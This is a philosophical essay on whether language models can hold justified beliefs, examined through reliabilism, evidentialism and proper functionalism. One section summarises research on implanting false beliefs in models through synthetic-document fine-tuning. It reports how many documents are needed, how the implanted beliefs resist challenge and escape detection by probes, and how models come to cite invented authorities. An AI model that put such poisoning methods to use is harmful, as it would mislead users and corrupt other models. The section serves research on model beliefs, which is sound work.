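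Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, also assesses the whole arrangement of model, records, tools and checkers. He considers the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead", which could come from a calibrated laboratory test or from a text-only model that has learned how laboratory reports usually read. The sentence means the same in both cases, but the laboratory test is subject to standards and later checks that could expose a mistake. Reynolds expects each addition to a model to help only with tasks that need it. Document search, for example, should help most where the model lacks access to records. If he is right, a reliability figure for the network alone is weak evidence of how reliable the same network is with a search tool, and a reliabilist would have to measure the larger system separately.

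### Over what range of circumstances?

Even when the type of process is fixed, the ratio depends on which uses of it count. Goldman's first paper leaves open whether to count only actual uses or possible ones as well. Alston argues that actual uses cannot be enough, because an instrument may be highly reliable even if nobody ever uses it, and a bad instrument used only once may happen to give the right reading.

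Judging a model's reliability over every possible input would be too demanding. Most possible strings of characters are nonsense, and a model that responded to them with confident claims would have a terrible record overall, however good it was on the questions people ask. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, describes a proposal by Buijsman that avoids this problem. He holds that a process can be reliable enough if it is reliable across a local range of circumstances similar to the actual one. The range must be large enough that the connection between input and output isn't an accident, since otherwise the stopped clock would count as perfectly reliable at 3:43.

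For "Canberra", the local range would include the same question in other words and questions about other capitals, but not the birthday of a minor Victorian clergyman. This gives much the same results as sorting by topic, without claiming that geography and birth dates involve different processes. Answering from the weights is a single process that is reliable around one question and unreliable around another. I think the approach's main drawback is that it needs a measure of similarity. This brings back the generality problem in a milder form. A question about the year Canberra was founded resembles a question about capitals in its subject and a question about birth dates in the kind of answer it requires.

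The encyclopedia reports Matthew Frise's point that a process can be more reliable at one time than at another, as weather forecasting is now more reliable than it was twenty years ago. A frozen network tends to become less reliable over time on subjects that change, such as who leads each country. Reliabilists have to decide whether an answer's justification depends on how reliable the network was in the earlier period or on how reliable it is when it gives the answer.

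### What a held-out test guarantees

The usual way to estimate a network's reliability is to test it on examples that its developers kept out of training. Grote and colleagues explain the reasoning. Suppose that some stable source of questions supplies both the test and all later use, and call the probability that the network answers a random question from that source correctly its accuracy. If the developers never used the test questions to choose or adjust the network, its success rate on the test is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy. With N independently drawn questions, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

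probability that the two differ by at least δ ≤ 2e^(−2Nδ²).

With 1,000 geography questions, the probability that the test result is off by five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%. With 200 birth-date questions, the same formula gives a limit of 74%, which is too high to be useful, but it limits the probability of an error of ten points or more to about 3.7%. Grote and colleagues point out that guarantees of this kind hold only before anyone draws the questions. Once drawn, the questions may be unrepresentative, and we cannot tell from the formula whether they are.

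Success on the training examples themselves gives much less assurance. A deep network can fit pure noise beautifully and then fail on new samples. Developers also spoil a test if they look at the results, adjust the network and test it again on the same questions, because they are then choosing a network partly for its luck on that test. For a language model there is the additional danger that the test questions are somewhere in the trillions of tokens of training text. (The facts themselves have to be there in some form, of course, since a model that had never met the name "Canberra" could hardly answer correctly. The test should use questions that the model has not seen together with their answers.)

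The guarantee also stops holding when the source of questions changes. Grote and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, where many early symptoms lost their predictive value as the virus mutated. They also describe networks that learn shortcuts, such as classifying diseases from annotations in the margins of medical images. Such a network can pass a test on held-out images from the same hospital, since those images have the annotations too, but fail at a hospital that doesn't annotate its images.

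A test set therefore measures reliability over one range of cases, which may not be the range that matters for justification. Like the thermometer's certificate, a test result is only evidence of reliability, so on Goldman's theory a model's belief can be justified before anyone tests the model. *Grounds for trust* (2019) addresses the separate question of when a user may trust a computer's output, and develops *computational reliabilism* to answer it for simulations.

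### Reliable without knowing it

Laurence BonJour's 1980 example of Norman is meant to show that reliability is not enough for justification. Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance, but he has no evidence for or against the idea that such powers exist or that he has one. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York City, with no accompanying image or feeling. The belief is true, but most people who hear the story think that Norman isn't justified in holding it.

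A model answering from its weights seems similar to Norman. It cannot recall reading an atlas, and it may have no information about its own record on geography. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* argues that reliabilism differs from the internalism it defends mainly because reliabilism does not require reflective access. An internalist will say that Norman and the model both lack any idea of why their beliefs are likely to be true.

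Goldman can resist this demand on general grounds, because young children and animals seem to have justified beliefs without having any beliefs about how those beliefs arise. This reply works against requiring every believer to have a theory of its own reliability, but it still allows us to require more of believers who can reflect. A chatbot that readily discusses its own limitations may be closer to Norman than to a toddler.

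The encyclopedia describes several other replies, including Goldman's later "approved list" view. On this view, people judge a belief by comparing its source with a mental list of processes they consider reliable or unreliable. Clairvoyance resembles the processes they consider unreliable, which explains why they judge Norman's belief unjustified. The view would also explain why people disagree about models, since some list chatbots as reliable and others as unreliable. But public opinion of chatbots can change overnight while a frozen network stays the same, so the view seems unsatisfactory as an account of whether the network's belief is justified, rather than of what people say about it.

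Lyons instead restricts which processes can justify beliefs that don't come from inference. They must belong to a system that works without reasoning the believer could inspect, and that developed through both learning and innate constraints. Norman's power sounds more like the result of a recent accident. A network's knowledge of capitals comes from learning, and its design could count as its innate constraints, though Lyons was writing about minds like ours.

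Goldman also suggests that Norman's belief starts out justified but has a defeater, since Norman presumably knows that people cannot ordinarily sense where the President is. This reply gives the most useful result for models. Much recent text describes how language models invent details about obscure people, so a model trained on it may well have information that counts against the birth dates it gives for them. It has much less reason to doubt its answers about capitals. The model could then lack justification for a correct belief about a birth date, for the same reason as Norman, while its belief about Canberra is still justified.

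Unlike Norman, Keith Lehrer's Truetemp (1990) has a device in his head, a tiny thermometer connected to a computer, which a surgeon secretly implanted. It gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature, and he accepts them without wondering where they come from. When he thinks it is 104 degrees, he is right, but Lehrer denies that he knows it, because he has no idea why the thought should be correct. If he also isn't justified in believing it, reliabilism is wrong about him too.

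This example is persuasive partly because the device is foreign to Truetemp, who had a working mind before the operation. A language model had no such mind before training, so everything it can do would count as an implant. That would be a poor reason to deny it justification, since it would rule out every belief of every trained system, however the system worked. The nearest parallel to Truetemp is a finished model after an engineer connects a temperature sensor directly to its activations. A reliabilist could require such a new source to become integrated with the rest of the system. If the sensor's readings influenced the model's advice about coats, and the model detected when a reading conflicted with a report of frost, the sensor would look much more like one of the model's own faculties. This requirement is plausible, but it adds a condition beyond how often the process yields truth.

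### The same system in a deceptive world

The new evil demon problem raises the opposite objection, that beliefs can seem justified even though the process that produces them is unreliable. Imagine people whose experiences are exactly like ours but come from a demon, so that nearly everything they believe about the objects around them is false. Their perception is unreliable in their world, so simple reliabilism implies that their beliefs are unjustified. But they respond to their experiences in the same way we do. Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, hold that justification depends on the quality of a believer's evidence. On this view, if the victims have the same evidence as we do, their beliefs should be just as justified as ours.

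One can set up something close to this case with networks. Take two copies of a system that answers questions from news reports. One receives genuine reports, and the other receives forgeries from an attacker who makes sure that most of them are false. For a while, the two happen to receive exactly the same words, some of which are true in the first copy's surroundings and false in the second's. If their random choices also match, the copies give the same answers. Yet only the first copy is reliable when each is measured in its own surroundings.

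Juan Comesaña replies that a process can be reliable in two senses. The second copy's process is reliable relative to our world, where most reports are honest, but unreliable relative to the world it is in, so the copy's beliefs are justified in one sense and not in the other. Goldman once proposed something similar, measuring reliability in "normal worlds", which Alston explains as worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. Both replies fit the intuition about the demon's victims. For a network, however, it is less obvious which surroundings should be the standard, because developers can deploy the same weights in many places.

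Other philosophers deny that the victims' beliefs are justified. Lyons points out that the victims' inferences are still conditionally reliable, and others consider the victims blameless. For the two copies, this answer seems to me better, or at least less mysterious. An engineer would want to know both that the second copy reasons well from what it receives and that nobody should rely on its conclusions. A reliabilist can state both facts by calling the reasoning conditionally reliable and the beliefs unreliable.

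Goldman had already considered the opposite kind of manipulation, in which a benevolent demon makes people's wishes come true, so that wishful thinking becomes reliable. Similarly, suppose a model invents names for software packages, and a programmer publishes a package under every name. The model's claims that these packages exist would then be mostly true. Goldman offers several solutions without settling on one. One is to judge a process's reliability only in environments that nobody has arranged to make its beliefs true or false. That seems right for the packages, but it means that a process can sometimes produce mostly true beliefs without justifying them.

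### Justified on one topic and unjustified on another

If the local range is the right one and the threshold is 80%, the model in the invented example has justified beliefs about geography and unjustified beliefs about obscure birth dates. Its 40 wrong geography answers may still express justified beliefs, while its 60 correct birth dates express unjustified ones, unless the model's confidence identifies a reliable subset of its birth-date answers. Whether the model's beliefs are justified therefore depends on the topic, as it does for a person who remembers faces well and names badly.

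What the developers rewarded makes no difference to this verdict. A model trained only to predict text, one trained to please users and one trained to give verifiable answers would all have justified beliefs about capitals if each reached the same reliability in the same circumstances. Even a model whose developers aimed only at truth may have unjustified beliefs about birth dates because its training text had too little about them. For a reliabilist, training matters because it produces the processes that form the model's beliefs. If learning is itself one of the processes being judged, it also matters how often that way of learning leads to truth.

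## Justification that depends on how a belief was acquired

Under Goldman's recursive clause, a belief someone holds today can be unjustified because of a mistake they made years ago, which is why he called his theory historical. By contrast, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, traditional foundationalists, who think all justified beliefs rest on a few basic ones, look only at the believer's present mental states. So do coherentists, who think beliefs justify one another by fitting together.

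Feldman and Conee's evidentialism is a time-slice account too. It holds that a belief is justified for a person at a given time exactly when it fits the evidence the person has then. The past matters only through its effect on that evidence. In an example of Feldman's, which the encyclopedia recounts, an expert and a novice bird-watcher both see a pink-spotted flycatcher land on a branch, and both believe that it is a pink-spotted flycatcher. Only the expert is justified, because the novice has jumped to the conclusion out of excitement. An evidentialist can explain the expert's justification by what the expert now remembers about how these birds look, without mentioning the years of practice behind that memory.

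### Sally and the broccoli

Goldman's case of Sally is harder for evidentialists, because she no longer remembers the part of her past that matters. Sally once read in a good newspaper that broccoli is healthy. She still believes it, but she has forgotten where she read it and has come across no other evidence either way. Suppose instead that she read it in an unreliable tabloid, and that her present state of mind is the same. Goldman holds that Sally's belief is justified if it came from the newspaper and unjustified if it came from the tabloid.

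An evidentialist has to give the same verdict in both cases, since Sally's present evidence is the same. The more attractive verdict is that she is justified in both, because she seems to remember the fact and has good reason to trust her memory in general. If she were justified in neither, most of what people remember would also be unjustified, since few people can say where they learned, for example, that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Sally may still not know that broccoli is healthy if her source was the tabloid, since justification doesn't guarantee knowledge.

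A problem with this option is that forgetting can make an unjustified belief justified. When Sally read the tabloid, she knew what sort of paper it was, so her evidence was poor and her belief unjustified. A year later she has only the impression of having learned the fact somewhere. If that impression now justifies her belief, it does so only because she has forgotten the source. Evidentialists can accept this, because she has lost the very information that counted against her belief. They can add that Goldman's verdict is useless to Sally as advice, since she could not discover by reflection that her source was a tabloid.

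That seems right about advice, but justification is supposed to be a good standing with respect to truth, and here Goldman has the stronger case. Anyone who found out about the tabloid would stop relying on Sally's word about broccoli, without finding any fault in how she thinks about it now. (An evidentialist will answer that this person has simply acquired evidence that Sally lacks.)

A language model is in Sally's position with nearly everything it learned in pre-training. Training on a passage adjusts the model's weights but leaves no record of which passage caused the adjustment. If the passage named its own source, the model may retain the source as another fact. But when a user asks where it learned about Canberra and it answers "from an atlas", the answer is probably a plausible guess rather than a memory.

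### Learning and recall

Two processes connect a source to a model's answer. Learning turns text into weights, and recall turns a prompt into an answer. Goldman treats human memory as conditionally reliable, and recall from weights is similar, since a model can perfectly reproduce what it learned and still be wrong because the text was wrong. On a historical account, justification depends on both processes, while on a time-slice account it depends only on the state that learning produced and how the model uses it.

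A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the two combine. Suppose that sources are right 90% of the time, and that when a source is right, the later steps (learning and recall together) preserve the truth 95% of the time. The proportion of true answers is then

0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855,

or about 85.5%. This assumes that each answer comes from a single source, that the later steps work equally well for every kind of claim, and that a false source never leads to a true answer. If lucky mistakes turned one false claim in ten into a true answer, the figure would be 86.5%. For a tabloid that is right 40% of the time, the same later steps give only 38%. With a threshold of 80%, answers from the good sources are justified and answers from the tabloid are not, although recall works identically in both cases.

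Each of these assumptions could be false for a real model. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudry and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can generalise surprisingly narrowly from fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), so the later steps probably work better for some questions than for others.

The assumption of a single source fails for any well-known fact. If three sources answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a model that learns the majority answer learns the truth 97.2% of the time, and about 92% of its answers are true. If the three sources are instead tabloids that are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time, so the model would do worse with three of them than with one. Web pages also copy from each other, so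 a thousand pages that agree may amount to very few independent sources.

For a model, then, the history of a belief usually consists of all the text that pushed the weights towards that answer, rather than a single event like Sally's reading of an article. On a historical account, whether the belief is justified depends on how often text of that kind leads to true beliefs. This brings back the generality problem, because we must first decide what kind of text it was.

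### What a model has to go on when it answers

Evidentialists face a different difficulty because they must say what evidence a model has when it answers. If a user pastes in a page from an atlas, or a search tool adds a document to the prompt, the model has that text as evidence much as a human reader would. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can also use what it has written. This reasoning can expose a conflict between two things the model has learned, but it comes from the same weights, so it can't recover a source that training discarded.

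When a model is asked for Australia's capital without any other context, it has only its weights to draw on. Whether they contain evidence depends on the kind of internalism one accepts. The encyclopedia distinguishes accessibilism, on which only what the believer can know by introspection or reflection can justify a belief, from mentalism, on which any of the believer's present mental states can. An accessibilist will find little to justify "Canberra", except perhaps a sense of confidence, if the model can report one accurately. A mentalist who grants that a model has stored beliefs can count its beliefs about the Australian parliament and its location as evidence. This gives the sensible result, without appealing to training, that "Canberra" has a good deal of support, whereas a birth date that the model associates only with a name has almost none.

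When evidence is in the prompt, researchers can check whether a model responds to it properly. *From Evidence to Belief* tested this with the 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. Each question came with the original supporting text, an altered version, or no text, and the model stated its answer and confidence. One altered version contradicted the original, and another gave the right answer for bad reasons, such as a guess or a vague memory in the science questions and faulty working in the mathematics questions. The table gives average results for GPT-3.5-turbo.

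| Text supplied | Science: confidence | Science: accuracy | Mathematics: confidence | Mathematics: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 74.0% | 7.8% |
| Original support | 94.3% | 84.1% | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| Contradicts the original | 82.7% | 57.2% | 93.1% | 2.3% |
| Right answer, bad reasons | 83.5% | 85.4% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

The original support affected the model as an evidentialist would hope, but the mathematics results are much less encouraging. Wrong working raised the model's confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell to about 2%. Trusting a misleading text may be reasonable on a science question, where the model might have no way to check it, but these were school-level word problems with detectable mistakes. Faulty working that ended in the right answer made the model almost as confident as correct working did. The model seems to have taken the answer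 from the text without evaluating the reasoning. Newer models may well do better.

Another test used science questions and varied the quality of the evidence, but always included the correct answer. Both models' stated confidence was higher when the text came from an authoritative source than when it came from an anonymous post or a private individual, though their accuracy did not always improve. So a model can take account of a source it has in front of it, as Sally could on the day she read the paper.

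### Implanted facts

Experiments with implanted facts resemble the tabloid case, because the researchers produce the source themselves and know that it is false. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, ran most of these experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. They wrote a detailed description of a world in which the false claim was true. A language model then planned, wrote and revised many kinds of documents that treated this world as real, and the researchers fine-tuned Haiku on 40,000 of them as though they were ordinary pre-training text.

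They tried twelve false claims. Four concerned events after the model's pre-training data ended, four concerned earlier events (for example, that twelve nations bid to host the 2034 World Cup, when Saudi Arabia was the only bidder), and four were egregious, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Two multiple-choice tests and an open question checked whether the model would give the false answer. In the hardest test, the model read descriptions of both the true and the false world and had to reason about which was more likely.

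The method worked for all but the most implausible claims. For the gravity claim, the model used the inverse cube law to solve a physics problem, but recognised that it was false when it saw the two descriptions side by side. This report defines a belief as a stable disposition that survives ordinary rewording, so it is doubtful that this model believed the inverse cube law. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which replicates some of these results, argues more generally that language models have collections of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs.

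In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how deep such beliefs go. They compared three ways of implanting 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a larger model from Meta: a persuasive instruction in the prompt, a targeted edit to the weights, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then tested whether the model used a claim in tasks that never mentioned it. For instance, a model that has been taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should give a higher estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, because the ovens would wear out sooner.

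Targeted editing mostly failed these tests. Prompting did well on them, but the prompted models often gave up the claim when another model argued against it over four turns. After document training, the models mostly kept the claim and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning also made almost no difference. A different model, Qwen3-32B, changed sides mid-reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. Egregious claims were again the exception, as models gave them up much more easily when challenged.

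These beliefs typically appeared after only 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, whereas pre-training can use trillions. The training may also affect other beliefs. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a 3-billion-weight model's related beliefs consistently changed in the expected direction, but unrelated beliefs that should have stayed the same also changed. An 8-billion-weight model's unrelated beliefs were more stable, but its related beliefs did not always change.

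Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a model believe false claims without retraining it for each one. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about false claims, using up to about 10,000 claims, and put each document's claim in a marked slot in the prompt. They then put new false claims in the slot and asked the model about them. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the claim without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

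The original model could often use a claim in the slot, and its answers almost always included where the claim came from. After training, the claim was still in the prompt, but the model's answers more often presented it as the model's own knowledge and sometimes cited invented authorities. This is like Sally talking about broccoli as something she had always known while the tabloid was still open in front of her. For an evidentialist, this change is for the worse because the model's evidence is still a bare assertion, but the model no longer treats it as one. It also shows that training can affect how a model uses present evidence, as well as what it stores.

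The 86% result is limited evidence because the new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and the beliefs were weaker under challenge than those from training on a single claim. A further round of training, which rewarded the model for acting on a claim without naming the prompt, raised the belief rate again. But Sutradhar and Roger note that this trained the model against the measure they were using, so the gain is hard to interpret.

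### When an implanted claim happens to be true

Suppose researchers pick one of Australia's eight state and territory capitals at random, and by chance they pick Canberra. They take a model that has never encountered any information about which city is Australia's capital, and fine-tune it on 40,000 documents that call the chosen city the capital. The model now answers correctly however the question is worded, and defends its answer in argument.

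On a historical account, the model's belief is unjustified. Learning from documents whose central claim was chosen at random leads to the truth about one time in eight, however well the model remembers them. The problem is the random choice, not the use of synthetic documents. If the researchers had first looked up the capital in an atlas, the same account would count the belief as justified, provided the later steps worked well enough. Wang and colleagues found that synthetic documents were as good as real ones, and sometimes better, at teaching models about true events that happened after their pre-training data ended.

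The researchers' choice of claims affects the circumstances in which the model learns, even if we follow Goldman and count only what happens inside the believer as part of its history. If researchers draw claims at random, a network that learns whatever its documents repeat will mostly learn falsehoods, so its way of learning is unreliable in those circumstances.

On a time-slice account, the random draw is irrelevant, and the verdict depends on what counts as present evidence. An accessibilist who finds nothing in the weights to support an ordinary model's answer will find nothing here either. A coherentist may well judge the belief justified, because training also implanted other beliefs that support it. For example, Slocum and colleagues implanted the false claim that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence. The training documents credited this to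 a Dr Elena Marconi and to an analysis of 14 million trades, both invented. When a user asked the trained model to repair a trading program, the model built the theory into its design and cited Marconi's research. Its beliefs about traders, Marconi and the analysis fit together very well because they all came from one description of an imaginary world.

Under Goldman's recursive clause, the belief about traders gets no justification from the belief about Marconi, because the Marconi belief was never justified. If the theory happened to be true, the model would have a true belief with elaborate support but no justification. This seems right, and it is hard to see how an account limited to the model's present state could reach the same result without also counting beliefs that came from real research as unjustified.

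An evidentialist might hope that a bad history always leaves some trace in the believer's present state. Slocum and colleagues tested something close to this by implanting 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and training probes to separate true statements from false ones on subjects outside the probes' training data. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. For the most plausible falsehoods, then, the probes found no trace of a bad origin, much as Sally retains no trace of the tabloid. A more powerful method might still find a difference, though a difference wouldn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves the claim.

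### Whether training favours reliable sources

Slocum and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Krasheninnikov and others which suggested that language models may learn during training to rely more on sources that look reliable, much as a careful reader believes a good newspaper over a tabloid. If so, what a model learns could be more accurate than its average source. Slocum and colleagues also cite research suggesting that when claims in the training text conflict, what a model learns depends on how often each claim appears.

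To test whether credibility mattered for implanted claims, researchers rewrote the synthetic documents. One version attributed the false claim to well-known people and institutions, another attributed it to fictional but believable ones, and a third left out all such marks of authority. None of these changes strongly affected belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Belief depended much more on whether the documents stated the claim clearly and agreed with one another.

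They then labelled every document as a synthetic text meant to instil a false belief, and in one version also listed the false parts. This lowered belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. If asked directly, the models could easily see that the labelled documents were untrustworthy, but this ability made little difference to what they learned. The models did not learn the false belief at all when the training examples were conversations with an instruction to pretend that the claim was true. Without the instruction, they did not believe the claim.

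Egregious claims were harder to implant. The probability that the original model assigned to a false answer predicted fairly well whether training would make it believe the claim, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures. Training in these experiments thus seems to filter claims by whether they fit what the model has already learned, and hardly at all by their source. This filter is useful if the model's earlier beliefs are mostly true, but it can't screen out plausible falsehoods, and it would also make a surprising truth harder to implant, even one from an excellent source.

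On a historical account, whether a belief is justified could depend on whether the learner treats reliable and unreliable sources alike. Suppose half of a model's claims come from sources that are right 90% of the time and half from tabloids that are right 40% of the time. A learner that treats them alike starts with claims that are 65% true, and if the later steps preserve truth 95% of the time, about 62% of its answers are true. If it ignored the tabloids, 85.5% of its answers would be true, though it would have fewer beliefs.

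These experiments may overstate how readily models accept claims from unreliable sources in pre-training, because 40,000 documents repeated one claim and hardly any contradicted it. Pre-training data includes conflicting claims from sources such as tabloids and atlases, and a model could learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest. But if models also largely ignore sources in ordinary training, the reliability of what they learn depends heavily on the people who choose the text. A developer who removes tabloids from the collection screens out unreliable sources for the model, as a careful reader does for herself.

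## Proper function: justification from what a faculty is for

Plantinga objects to reliabilism, whether or not the theory considers a belief's history, because a process can produce true beliefs by accident. In *Proper Functionalism*, Boyce and Plantinga describe Sam, who has a rare brain lesion that fills his mind with absurdly false beliefs. But one of the processes it causes makes its victims believe that they have a brain lesion, and that process is never wrong. Sam has no evidence for this belief and attributes his strange ideas to his own originality, so he hardly seems to know that he has a lesion.

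A language model could be in the same position. Suppose a memory fault scrambles its weights so that most of its answers become false, and that this fault always makes the model answer that its weights are corrupt. That answer is true whenever the fault produces it, but the model hasn't detected anything.

Plantinga (1993) gives a more ordinary case in *Why We Need Proper Function*. He imagines drinking too much vodka and seeing pink rats crawl over his bed. His vision is reliable, since most of the beliefs it gives him are true, but here it malfunctions, so his belief about the rats has no warrant. A reliabilist can answer that the relevant process is vision after too much vodka, which is unreliable. Plantinga replies that if process types are narrow enough to deny warrant to the belief about the rats, they will also be narrow enough to grant it to the belief in the lesion case.

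Reliabilists have other ways to exclude the lesion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism*, John Greco thinks the problem is that the lesion isn't integrated with the rest of Sam's mind, not that it is unhealthy. Ernest Sosa requires a warranted belief to come from a faculty, which a lesion is not. Plantinga answers Sosa that a faculty is the sort of thing that can work well or badly, so Sosa is implicitly relying on proper function. This seems a fair reply to Sosa but not to Greco, because one could measure how well a process is integrated with the rest of a mind or network without asking what the process is for. The lesion case therefore shows that reliability isn't enough, but it doesn't establish that proper function is the missing condition.

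### Plantinga's four conditions

To a first approximation, a belief has warrant in Plantinga's sense if it meets four conditions:

1. The faculties that produce the belief are functioning properly.
2. They are working in an environment similar enough to the one their design is for.
3. The part of the design plan that governs them aims at true belief.
4. That part of the plan is a good one, so that beliefs formed according to it in such an environment are very likely to be true.

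The more firmly the person holds such a belief, the more warrant it has.

Boyce and Plantinga give a reason for each condition. The lesion shows the need for proper function. The second condition is needed because someone whose design plan suited another environment might function perfectly in this one and be wrong about nearly everything. The third is needed because some parts of our design may aim at something other than truth, as when optimism helps a patient survive a dangerous illness. The fourth excludes the work of an incompetent angel who tries to create rational beings. Her creatures function just as she designed them to, but most of their beliefs are absurd, and the occasional true one is true by luck.

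A design plan specifies how a thing is supposed to work. In *Warrant*, Plantinga treats it as a set of triples, each made up of a circumstance, a response and a purpose. For example, a car's thermostat should open when the coolant reaches 200°F, and its opening serves a purpose. A plan doesn't cover everything that might happen, so a radio's plan doesn't specify how it should work under a steamroller. It also leaves out by-products. If a refrigerator squawks whenever a screwdriver touches a certain wire, the squawk results from the design but isn't part of the plan. A true belief caused by a tumour pressing on the brain is at best a by-product of this kind.

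Plantinga lists computers among the things that have design plans. He allows that evolution may have given us ours, but the clearest cases involve a conscious designer with some end in mind, so being artificial doesn't prevent a system from meeting his conditions. An ordinary program might look up capitals in a table its programmer copied from official records. If it could have beliefs at all, its belief that Canberra is Australia's capital would easily meet the four conditions. A neural network is harder to judge because nobody chooses its weights one by one.

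Goldman objected that Plantinga has a generality problem of his own, since he has to say which faculties there are. Plantinga replies that he does not measure a belief's warrant by the reliability of its faculty, so the lack of a list of faculties leaves his theory incomplete rather than wrong. That reply is less convincing when we apply the fourth condition to a network. The model in the earlier invented example was unreliable about obscure birth dates but reliable about factual questions overall, so whether a correct birth date meets the condition depends on which part of the plan governs it. We might be able to settle that kind of question for a radio by checking the engineer's drawings, but there are no such drawings for a trained network.

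### Functions without a designer

Graham explains functions by history instead of by a designer's intentions. His starting point is Larry Wright's analysis, on which the function of X is Z if and only if

1. X does Z, and
2. X is there because it does Z.

A heart pumps blood and makes a rhythmic noise. We have hearts because they pump blood, not because they make noise, so only pumping is a function. The second condition requires a feedback mechanism, in which what a thing does helps explain why things of that kind exist or persist. In Garson's example, biologists who claim that zebra stripes have the function of deterring biting flies often mean to explain why zebras have stripes.

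A badly malformed heart fails both conditions, since it can't pump blood and so can't be there because it pumps blood. But it is still supposed to pump blood. Graham therefore applies the conditions to hearts as a type. Past hearts pumped blood, and this explains why there are hearts now, including the malformed one. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) argues that definitions of function that leave out history deal badly with items that cannot perform their function.

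Mark Bedau found a problem that the distinction between types and individual items doesn't solve. In a case he took from Richard Dawkins, clay crystals in a stream cause sediment to build up in layers that copy the crystals' pattern. The layers form a dam, which keeps the stream from washing the clay away. The crystals build dams and are there because they do, so they meet Wright's conditions. Yet building dams is only something they do, not their function, and nothing has gone wrong if they fail to do it.

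Graham's remedy, which follows several earlier writers, is to require a benefit. Z is a function of X in a system S if and only if

1. X does Z in S,
2. Z benefits S, and
3. X exists in S because Z benefits S.

Pumping blood benefits an animal, whereas nothing can benefit a clay dam. The remedy, however, makes the theory depend on a notion of benefit that Graham openly leaves unexplained. It is easy to say what benefits an animal, but much harder to say what, if anything, benefits a neural network.

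The third condition prevents a lucky benefit from counting as a function. Noses usefully hold up glasses, but that is not why we have noses. Similarly, a belief-forming process has the function of producing true beliefs only if the truth of those beliefs was beneficial and that benefit helps explain why the process persists. If patients' optimism persists because hopeful patients recover more often, its function is to help patients recover, even when the optimistic beliefs are true.

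### Warrant as normal functioning

The same history determines how a thing is supposed to work. Normal functioning is the way the item worked when it acquired its function, and normal conditions are the circumstances in which it acquired that function, or relevantly similar ones. A surgeon might remove a patient's heart, place it in a dish and keep it beating with electrical wires. The heart is functioning normally, since it is beating as it should, but it pumps no blood because it is outside normal conditions.

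Graham distinguishes three standards for an item with a function: fulfilling its function, functioning normally, and fulfilling its function because it is functioning normally. For a process whose function is to form true beliefs reliably, these become standards for belief. The table applies them to some familiar cases, treating a true belief as fulfilling the function on that occasion.

| Case | Belief is true | Process functions normally | True because of normal functioning |
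|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sees a red ball in daylight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone reads the right time from a stopped clock | Yes | Yes | No |
| A brain in a vat seems to see a red ball | No | Yes | No |
| A drunk man hits on the true belief that the Pope is in Barcelona | Yes | No | No |
| A drunk man sees pink rats | No | No | No |

Graham identifies warrant with normal functioning, so the beliefs in the first three cases are warranted. The brain in a vat receives false experiences from a computer, and its beliefs about its surroundings are almost entirely wrong, but like the heart in the dish, it is working as it should. If warrant instead required a process to fulfil its function, an animal would lose its warrant as soon as it unknowingly left its normal surroundings. Burge (2020), in *Entitlement*, calls scepticism a curiosity in the growth of ordinary knowledge and does not think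 we must defeat it before we can know anything. Graham's verdict on the vat doesn't defeat scepticism, because the brain's warranted beliefs are still false.

On this account, warrant stays tied to truth because a process confers warrant only if it is reliable in normal conditions. Reliabilists who measured reliability in "normal worlds" had trouble saying which worlds those are. Graham answers that the process's history determines which conditions are normal. In the earlier example, two copies of a system answer from news reports, and one copy receives forgeries. If the system acquired the function of forming true beliefs while working with honest reports, honest reports are its normal conditions. The deceived copy still functions as it should, and its false beliefs are warranted.

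Michael Bergmann reaches a similar position by dropping the environmental condition from Plantinga's conditions and offering the rest as a theory of justification. He adds the requirement that the believer doesn't take the belief to be defeated. In *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions*, Graham also now describes the warrant from normal functioning as prima facie, so other information can presumably still defeat it.

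A believer can meet these standards without following them as rules. A heart doesn't follow rules when it beats, and Graham thinks that an ape can have a warranted belief about what it sees without being able to think about evidence or truth. A system might therefore meet a standard of good reasoning even if it could not represent that standard.

### Where functions come from

On Graham's theory, a mind's functions must come from feedback from benefits, but the theory doesn't require any particular kind of feedback, and he describes several. Many critics assume instead that only God or natural selection could give a mind its functions.

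Natural selection is the familiar source of functions. Birds eat the brown beetles on a green plant and overlook the green ones, so in time nearly all the beetles are green, and their colour has the function of hiding them. Selection of this kind usually takes many generations, but selection also maintains useful traits by removing harmful mutations in every generation. A trait can therefore have a function because of recent selection, however long ago it first spread.

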